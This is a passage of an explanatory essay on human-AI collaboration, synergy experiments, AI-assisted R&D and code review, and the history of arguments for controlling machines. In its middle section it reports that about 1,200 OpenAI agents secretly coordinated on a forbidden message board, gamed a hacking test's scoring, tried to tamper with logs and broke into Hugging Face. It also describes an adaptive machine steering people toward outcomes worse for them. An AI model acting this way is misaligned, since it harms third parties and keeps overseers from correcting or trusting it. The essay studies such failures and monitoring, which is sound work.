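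Biswas and colleagues therefore trained their agent in stages. They first trained simulated partners to adjust to simple agents that didn't adapt. Then they stopped training those partners and trained the final agent to work with them. The final agent had to learn how its behavior would affect a partner that was watching it.

Twenty-five people each played two rounds of five games with this agent and two with PACE, an agent trained by an earlier method. They delivered the dish in 79.6 percent of games with the new agent and 52.0 percent with PACE. Their success rate rose over the five games of a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. The study is small, but it is reasonable evidence that training an agent to work with partners who adapt helps. It does not measure assistance gain or synergy, because neither player could make the dish alone.

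The adaptation may have been less equal than it sounds. In tests with simulated partners who could make every recipe, the agent committed to a recipe first in about 80 percent of games, and the partner followed in 84 percent of those. This is harmless if nobody cares which salad they make, but if a person had wanted a different one, her game would still have counted as a success in the delivery rate.

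*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) studies what happens when a person and a machine have different goals. It reports three experiments with 20 people each. A person moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height was her cost, and it depended on both her action h and the machine's action m, which she couldn't see. The machine could see h and had a cost of its own.

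In the third experiment, the machine responded to her action h with m = Lh. It tried two slightly different values of L and moved L toward the one that gave a lower value of its own cost function, without needing to infer what she wanted.

In an invented example of how this could steer her, the machine's cost is ½m² − hm + h², as in the first experiment, and the person's cost is (h − 1)² + m². If the machine responds with m = Lh, her best choice is h = 1/(1 + L²).

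| L | Her best choice of h | Her cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.025 |

The person makes the best available choice every time, but the machine keeps changing how each choice affects her. In the real experiment, people's actions also moved toward the outcome that was best for the machine and worse for them.

The first two experiments used the same costs but different learning rules, and had the opposite result. Faster or more sophisticated adaptation by the machine shifted the outcome in the person's favor, so mutual adaptation can benefit either side. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that people may need to limit such algorithms when the machine's goals conflict with theirs. The task was much simpler than a conversation with an AI assistant, so the experiments show that this kind of steering is possible but not how common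 it is.

### What the scores leave out

Most of these experiments are short, so they can't show whether synergy rises or falls as people get used to an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their averages don't measure changes in people's skills.

The roles are also narrow, with people making the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which neither partner's proposals are authoritative. Results from systems where the AI only advises can't show how well that arrangement would work.

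A score may also count errors equally even when their consequences differ greatly. Suppose an AI reading 1,000 scans misses 5 tumors and raises 15 false alarms, while a doctor working with it misses 1 and raises 29. The AI makes 20 errors and the pair makes 30, so synergy is negative. But if missing a tumor is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted total is 265 for the AI and 79 for the pair, so a hospital should keep the doctor.

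The most important omission from these experiments, for Licklider's argument, is goal-setting. Somebody else normally chooses the questions, as with FrontierMath, and often the possible answers too. Negative synergy on such tasks is good evidence against having a person check every answer, but weak evidence about whether people should help choose the questions.

Turchi and colleagues point out that in fields such as urban planning, people often disagree about the goal itself. An experiment could include such disagreement by giving planners, an AI, and planners working with the AI the same records of a town's road accidents and asking each what the town should fix first. Residents could judge the proposals without knowing who made them. But parents might prefer a safer route to school and shopkeepers a better main road, and averaging their ratings would hide that disagreement.

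## People and AI agents at work

Companies that deploy AI agents can follow people for months as they do their own jobs, which most laboratory experimenters can't do. But the companies with the most data usually also sell the agents, so readers need to know who measured what.

### How people use Claude

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index that sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. Poleg's *AI at Work* lists the patterns behind each label. In automation, the user hands over a whole task, or lets Claude work and reports the results back to it, perhaps by pasting in an error message. In augmentation, the user learns something from Claude, works through several versions of a task with it, or gets feedback on her own work.

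Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the first edition of the index put augmentation at 57 percent and automation at 43 percent. By September 2025 the two were about even in the Claude app. Businesses also use Claude through a programming interface, where their own software sends the requests, and Anthropic (2025) classified 77 percent of that use as automation. In conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen to just over half in the app, while automation still dominated in the programming interface.

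These figures are self-reported and describe Claude's users, not workers in general. The labels also don't measure whether people can now handle harder problems, which Engelbart would have wanted to know. Someone who asks for five versions of a cover letter counts as augmented even if she gets no better at writing one.

Anthropic's later study of scientists bears more directly on Licklider's hopes. It covers 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, and IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) gives these results:

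| Type of work | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude research sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Research ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

This fits the division of labor Licklider proposed, in which people form the hypotheses and computers test them. It fits much less well with his aim of getting computers to help formulate problems. But a scientist may get a new idea while Claude is analyzing her data, and the study would probably count that session as analysis.

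### Who leads the research at AI companies

AI companies also use agents to build their next models. Anthropic rates this work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

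Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so people still closely directed about two-thirds of it. None of the work reached AL5. These figures are self-reported too, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. The models could easily miss decisions that researchers made in conversation and didn't write down.

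OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives self-reported figures for its own researchers. In mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the human total. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

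The last figure suggests that people still add something to long tasks, but it doesn't measure synergy, because OpenAI did not run the same tasks without the interventions. A researcher may have rescued a failing agent or just changed her mind about what she wanted. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

OpenAI's researchers now ask their colleagues for less help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Asking for less help probably saves time, but the sessions may also have taught each team what the others were doing. Licklider and Taylor had hoped that computers would help people share their mental models.

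METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check on Anthropic in November 2026, after having access to the company's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

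METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### A company that doubled its output

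The best evidence on how agents change ordinary work comes from a mid-sized business software company that pays for commercial AI coding tools and let outside researchers study its records. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the code.

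*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Developers adopted AI at different times, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If the new target alone made everyone submit 10 percent more pull requests, for example, only an increase beyond 10 percent would count as an effect of AI.

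The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Each developer's output rose by only about 12 percent when they started using AI, but it kept growing as they used it more. In the main estimate, this accumulated use added about 31 percent by April 2026. Together, the two effects raised output to roughly 1.46 times its earlier level (1.12 × 1.31). The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected the whole company.

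A short experiment would have found only the initial 12 percent gain, much as the knee control would have beaten the mouse in a one-day test. However, He and colleagues could not randomly assign developers to use AI, and productive developers may use it more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable for AI, with no limits on its use and many new projects. In code repositories from before 2022, the gain was about 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

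The extra code had to go through review. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. Reviewers handled more pull requests in total, but they could not keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
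| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of changes that people approved without comment stayed at about half. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, so this does not prove carelessness. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality did not suddenly drop. But He and colleagues point out that counting undone changes misses many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

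Reviewers at this company do not seem to have skipped code because AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as the others. Volume was more likely the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap between those and AI ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after a correction for who contributed what. But the review rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

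Volume alone may not explain the lack of review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests to open-source projects by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Projects also approved these pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

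In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days collaborating on more ways to deceive its scoring system, including attempts to tamper with logs. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files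 on the board, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI shut down the affected training service on 20 July, a week after that period ended. Reading every item on the board, at 30 seconds each, would have taken a person about 73 eight-hour days. People at OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but like the pilots at Strasbourg, they did not know that they needed to.

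In this hacking test, the agents shared knowledge with each other that their overseers lacked. The usual picture of one person working with one machine leaves this out, and a study of how well a person supervises a single agent would have missed the problem. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, so audit trails need protection from the agents they record. A single incident in a test gives little evidence of how often office agents will misbehave.

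Companies increasingly use software to monitor their AI agents. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. As Mint describes it, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. At more than a billion agent decisions a month, that is roughly one human case for every four or five million decisions. Staff could not read everything this many agents do, so they depend on the monitors to pick the right 50 cases. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails applies here too.

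### An agenda for collaborative agents

The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in an October 2026 essay that AI research puts too much effort into automating work and too little into helping people and AI work together, though they don't oppose automation in general. They think collaboration raises technical problems that researchers tend to neglect. Several of these problems resemble Licklider's prerequisites for symbiosis, such as shared computers and better displays.

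Unger and Narayanan want "white box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that people can intervene before the work is finished. Licklider wanted something similar from a display on which a person and a computer could both write and draw. He had less reason to worry about hidden reasoning, because people had written every step of his computer's program. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, with no record of the sketches and revisions, may produce a similar painting without being able to explain the steps.

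Programming is an exception, because public repositories record how code developed. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents learned to write only finished machine code. Programmers could accept or reject the result but could hardly work on it, and they would probably feel replaced. Law and medicine are closer to that world. Some companies have started recording how people in other occupations do their jobs, often to automate the work, though the same records could help train agents that show their work. An agent could still show steps other than the ones that produced its answer, so users would need to test its explanations on new cases, as Pask tested his students.

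Another goal is speed. Licklider's computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he wanted many users to share it. Today the person often waits for the agent, which Unger and Narayanan compare to talking with someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. They think faster agents could restore the absorption that many programmers say they lost when they began supervising agents instead of writing code, but this is a hypothesis. Faster replies would not help the reviewers in He and colleagues' study, who already had too much to read, unless the agent also delivered its work in pieces small enough to follow.

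Unger and Narayanan also want people to be able to steer an agent continually. At present a user typically gives it a task, walks away and comes back to check the result. In 1960 Licklider complained that people had to tell a computer every step, while they could give another person just a goal. The difficulty of programming kept people involved whether they liked it or not. Language models have largely removed that difficulty and made it easier to walk away, so designers of agents now have to give people a reason and a way to stay involved.

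In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said he hopes for human-AI "co-superintelligence" in the long run. He expects AI to amplify what people can do and advises them to build skills that complement it. If the term means that people and AI together will outperform even very capable AI alone, it requires synergy, which experiments have not found on average. Narayanan could reply that those experiments put AI into old ways of working. He points out that factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and that it took 40 years to reorganize factories around electric power.

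### Whether people only slow a firm down

A manager might object that this collaboration takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Suppose review takes a fifth of the time needed to produce software, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The whole job is then 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, times as fast. Without review it would be 12.5 times as fast, so a firm whose competitors have dropped review will feel pressure to do the same.

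This is a strong objection to having a person check everything. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as human review decreased, and experiments that found negative synergy also support the objection. But a review that slows the firm down may still be worth its cost. If it takes $25 of a reviewer's time and prevents a serious fault in one change out of 200, it pays whenever such a fault costs more than $5,000 on average. If AI improves so that review prevents a serious fault in only one change out of 2,000, the average fault has to cost more than $50,000. The firm might then stop reviewing changes to the color of a button and keep reviewing changes to its payment system.

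Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses have turned toward collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation. If collaboration is profitable, firms will have their own reasons to adopt it, but they have less reason to pay for oversight that mainly protects other people. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so another company suffered part of the harm from the failure to notice them.

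## The first arguments about control: Wiener, Ashby and Good

In the Hugging Face attack, people could have stopped the machines but did not learn in time that they needed to. Norbert Wiener (1960) described this kind of failure in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published that May, two months after Licklider proposed man-computer symbiosis. Wiener started from much the same facts as Licklider. Both men described people and computers as coupled but very different from each other.

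Licklider expected the partnership to work because of these differences, and he saw the computer's greater speed mainly as a reason to share the computer among users. Wiener thought the difference in speed was dangerous. He expected disaster "wherever two agencies essentially foreign to each other are coupled" without fully communicating about their common purpose.

The computer pioneer Turing (1951) had already raised the subject on a BBC radio program, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his view that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing's forecast was about ability and doesn't explain why a machine that people had built to serve them would harm them, which Wiener tried to do.

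### Machines that surprise their makers

Wiener rejected a common argument that machines were safe. The argument was that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put in, so its operators could always step in and change what it was doing. His main evidence against it was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener later explained how such a program learns. It scores each legal move on features such as mobility and the number of pieces, each with its own weight. After some games, it changes the weights to favor positions that occurred mostly in wins. For example, if the weights for command of the board, mobility and pieces are 9, 4 and 4, a move that rates 2 for command gets 18 points, and one that rates 3 for mobility and 2 for pieces gets 20. If the program changes the weights to 10, 3 and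 2, the first move gets 20 points and the second 13. Samuel wrote the program but did not fully foresee how it would come to score moves. If he had, Wiener argued, he should have had no trouble beating it.

Samuel could have switched off his checkers program at any time, so being unable to predict its moves did not mean he had lost control of it. He was also no expert at checkers, and after some practice he could beat it again. Wiener claimed only that such programs escape their makers' "completely effective control". Samuel was less worried, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

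### Why the purpose has to be right beforehand

Wiener accepted that people may always be able to understand a machine's behavior eventually. But the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, and then their criticism comes too late. He compared people in this situation to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

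In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A bottle factory is not especially fast, and the owner could have stopped it on any day if he had known, so speed is only one reason a correction can come too late.

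If people can't correct a machine in time, the instructions they gave it matter a great deal. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought that machines, like the magic in such stories, would give people what they asked for and not what they meant. His most serious example was a program that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from enough real wars without wiping out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the program might win by those rules and destroy the country.

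This reasoning underlies Wiener's warning about getting the purpose right, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell later made central to his own case for control. But the warning applies to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can interfere effectively once they have started. If people can interrupt a machine or undo what it has done, they can work out some of the purpose as they go. The town clerk who wanted a fair summary discovered what she meant by "fair" only by discussing examples, and no one was harmed in the meantime. A supporter of relational alignment can therefore accept Wiener's argument and try to keep machines interruptible.

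Wiener also gave a reason to expect difficulties with this. A machine of this kind learns from a clear test of success, such as winning at checkers. He contrasted this with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, which nobody could learn to win because the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. A user whose wishes change while she works with a machine is a little like the Queen, so a relational designer has to say what the machine should learn from her when an answer that was right yesterday may no longer be right.

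### The slavery paradox

Wiener thought slavery was bad because it was cruel, but he also thought it contradicted itself. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and obedient. Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

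This is a problem for control because people want an intelligent machine partly so that it will notice what they have missed. A machine that follows every order exactly will carry out their mistakes too, but one that uses its own judgment will sometimes act against their wishes. In a 1949 essay that Vice quotes, Wiener had written that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance".

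Partnership doesn't solve the problem of control. The Greek philosopher didn't need to rebel to influence his master, because he could give advice that his master was unable to judge. He could have done the same as a free man and a friend, and a machine that people treat as a colleague could influence them in the same way.

Wiener's claim is about "complete" intelligence and is less convincing for anything narrower. A chess engine plays far better than any person but does nothing to control its owner's life. A slave also has wishes of his own, which a machine may not have. However, a machine can steer people without wishes. In one of the experiments on mutual adaptation, a machine drew people toward choices that were worse for them just by following a rule that lowered its own costs.

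In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described people he called gadget worshipers, who are impatient with human unreliability and delighted to replace their subordinates with machines. He suspected that they also wanted to avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions. He warned that if your plans are morally doubtful, a mechanical slave "will never reprove you, even to the extent of a questioning glance". The warning suggests that he saw some safety in a subordinate who objects.

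A relational designer could build on that by making a machine that questions doubtful orders before carrying them out. But the Greek philosopher could also have objected to his master's orders for reasons of his own, and a less intelligent master would have had trouble telling which objections were honest. People who rely on a machine's objections therefore have to keep using their own judgment. Wiener said in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, that there was a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

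### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Even an attentive controller who always acts in time has limited control over outcomes. To work out the limit, Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome.

Suppose a current pushes a boat off course by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and the helmsman can steer back by only 2, 6 or 10 degrees:

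| Push from the current | Correction | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees | 2 degrees | −1, 0, 1 or 2 degrees |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 degrees | 6 degrees | −1, 0, 1 or 2 degrees |
| 9, 10, 11 or 12 degrees | 10 degrees | −1, 0, 1 or 2 degrees |

With three corrections for twelve pushes, four different errors remain possible, and no other three corrections would leave fewer. Each correction produces a particular error for only one size of push, so three corrections can produce the same error for at most three pushes. Covering all twelve pushes therefore takes at least 12/3, or four, different errors. In general, c responses to r disturbances leave at least r/c different outcomes.

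Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities, which he usually measured in logarithms. His law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "variety can destroy variety", is that the variety of the outcomes, V_O, is at least V_D − V_R, where V_D is the variety of the disturbances and V_R that of the responses. For the boat, the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

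Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is a fact about how outcomes can be arranged in a table. No new invention can refute it, but it applies only if its assumptions hold. Its basic form assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. If each response gave the same outcome for two of the twelve disturbances, the minimum would fall from four outcomes to two. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of reduction buffering.

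A helmsman can stop a boat by dropping anchor, whatever the current is doing, so he needs only one response to get that outcome. A stop button that always works is similar. Ashby's law therefore doesn't imply that people need a separate response for everything a machine might do if they only want to be able to switch it off. They need more responses if they also want the machine to reach a goal.

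The law also assumes that the regulator can tell which disturbance has occurred. If the helmsman could choose any of twelve corrections but his gauge showed only a weak, medium or strong current, he would in effect have three responses again. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who can each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they can send him 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's movements amount to ten million. Even if he knew every enemy movement, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a 12-hour day.

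Someone who supervises thousands of AI agents is in much the same position as the general. She can restrict what the agents may do, have other machines help her, or accept some outcomes that she did not choose. She would have to control the helping machines too, but giving them a few conditions to enforce may be easier than choosing every action herself. She may also not need complete control, because the law counts outcomes without measuring how bad they are. For example, a boat that is never more than two degrees off course may be steered well enough.

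The helmsman may have no gauge and learn about the current only from the boat's drift. Ashby showed that a regulator of this kind, which corrects errors after they appear, can't be perfect. The better it works, the smaller the errors become, and the less information it gets about the disturbance. But he thought it extremely useful where harm comes in degrees, because small errors then give enough warning to prevent large ones.

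People and machines that work together for a long time will make many small mistakes and may learn something from each, so relational alignment has many chances to improve through correction by error. However, users of a machine that rarely makes small mistakes have little evidence about how it might make a large one, and correction by error doesn't help if the first serious mistake is fatal.

### Good's intelligence explosion

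In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

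"Unquestionably" is too strong, because later rounds of improvement might bring smaller gains than earlier ones, as with Engelbart's self-reinforcing cycle. If every generation of machines improved on its predecessor by 10 percent, ability would double in about seven generations. But if the first gain was 10 percent and each later one was half the previous gain, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

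Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, although "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Without this condition, Good sounds much more confident than he was, but Gizmodo notes that later writers almost always leave it out. The quotation in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, for example, stops just before the condition.

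The condition is hard to meet, because people would need to know that the machine was docile before they could trust its advice on keeping it docile. Good was also asking for the combination of intelligence and obedience that Wiener thought impossible. He seems to have believed that people could choose a machine's aims separately from its abilities. In a passage on the coming "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". If that worked, a machine could be highly intelligent and still aim to serve, and Wiener's paradox would be much weaker. But Good mostly proposed training machines as one would a child, by demonstrating tasks and reinforcing good behavior, and these proposals don't show how anyone would know that a machine had adopted the aim.

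Until then, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in a very close relationship, "sometimes called 'symbiotic'". This closely matches the interim period Licklider described, although Good doesn't name him there and preferred the word "biomechanical". He cited the mathematician Max Newman's 1946 remark that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". Good thought people had the advantage in imagination, but perhaps not for long, since many ideas that take imagination for an amateur chess player are routine for a master.

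He also wanted the machine to handle ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. A relational reply could start with this mutual teaching. While people still understand the subject well enough, they could test the machine's explanations and learn when to rely on its advice, including its advice about control.

But Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. People might spend years learning when to trust one machine and then have to depend on its successor, which no person had designed.

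## Why the later AI risk tradition chose control

Most writers on AI risk after Good concluded that people must settle machines' goals, or make sure they can stop the machines, before machines begin designing their successors. They seldom argued against partnership in Licklider's sense. Some doubted that related ideas, such as upgrading the human brain, would work, and others hardly discussed partnership at all. Vernor Vinge was the most sympathetic to it.

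### Vinge's hope for a safer road

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, from computer networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and thought they were probably much easier than AI because human beings already contain solutions to the hardest development problems. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

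Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov played Topalov in León. He also wanted users to guide decision-support systems as much as the systems informed users.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than AI, but he finished the essay sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to see competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person.

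### Yudkowsky on goals and augmentation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, approached safety through the design of a machine's goals. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the features that would make an AI benevolent. The topics he listed in his announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), include "Bayesian programmer-affirmed supergoals", which suggests an AI that treats its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence. Stuart Russell's group later developed a similar idea mathematically.

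Yudkowsky (2006) considered augmenting people in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which appeared two years later. The passage, reproduced in the blog post *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), discusses scanning a person's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then slowly upgrading it. The computer would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought, so it would need far more computing power than the brain itself. Anyone able to do this would therefore already have plenty of hardware for attempting AI.

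At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky predicted that it would be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird or graft jet engines onto it. The comparison is an argument against rebuilding the brain, but not against Licklider's proposal, which was more like putting a pilot in the aircraft. Yudkowsky also wasn't confident that AI was the easier or safer approach. He wrote that he "may switch jobs" if somebody found a safer technique for augmenting people that was powerful enough to matter.

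### A debate about Engelbart

Yudkowsky discussed the augmentation program directly in 2008, after the economist Robin Hanson used it as a test case for whether a small group with tools for improving its own tools could advance faster than the rest of the world. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson (2008) thought Engelbart had been unusually well placed to try, because he understood early what computers could do and had a skilled team. Yet the team lost its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

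Yudkowsky answered in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the work to the human brain. A computer could make cutting and pasting text easier, but it could not help anyone think of a good argument. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort of writing goes into the mechanics of typing, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent.

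Each gain also has to produce further gains. Suppose better tools make a team 50 percent more productive, which lets it build tools that raise productivity by another 10 percent, and then tools that raise it by another 1 percent. The team ends up about 67 percent more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), and the process nearly stops. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction that dies out because each fission triggers, on average, less than one more. He thought the result might be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work.

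Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart. His criticism of the self-reinforcing cycle is still reasonable, since Engelbart's group never measured it. Language models can now help with the argument as well as the typing. This answers part of his objection, but it also fits his prediction that large gains would come when machines did more of the thinking.

### Bostrom and Russell on partnership

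Nick Bostrom's early paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines superintelligence by its performance and leaves open what it is made of, so it does not have to be a separate machine. MIRI also lists biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces among the possible routes to superintelligence.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that implants connecting brains to computers were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits by using a computer outside the body. The eye already sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, but the brain is slow to make sense of them, and a faster connection would not change that. This is a good argument against implants, but it doesn't apply to Licklider's partnership, in which the person and the computer communicated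 through a screen.

Russell came closer to discussing partnership in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought human-machine teams were a desirable goal, but pointed out that a team fails if its members have conflicting objectives. Recommending teamwork therefore draws attention to the alignment problem without solving it. He was more critical of merging with machines, and remarked that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

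Russell's point about teams is correct but incomplete. Two people often start a project with different objectives and resolve the differences as they work, so teamwork can help them reach agreement. His argument shows only that they can't count on this.

### The case for control

None of these writers sets out the whole case for control in one place, but together they supply five premises:

1. The human share of the pair's work shrinks as machines improve.
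2. Machines come to act faster than people can correct them.
3. Intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable machine may want something harmful.
4. Competition rewards whoever drops the slower human partner.
5. Some failures are irreversible.

If all five are true, people can't rely on working things out with the machine along the way. They need to get its goals right, or make sure they can stop it, while they still have the advantage.

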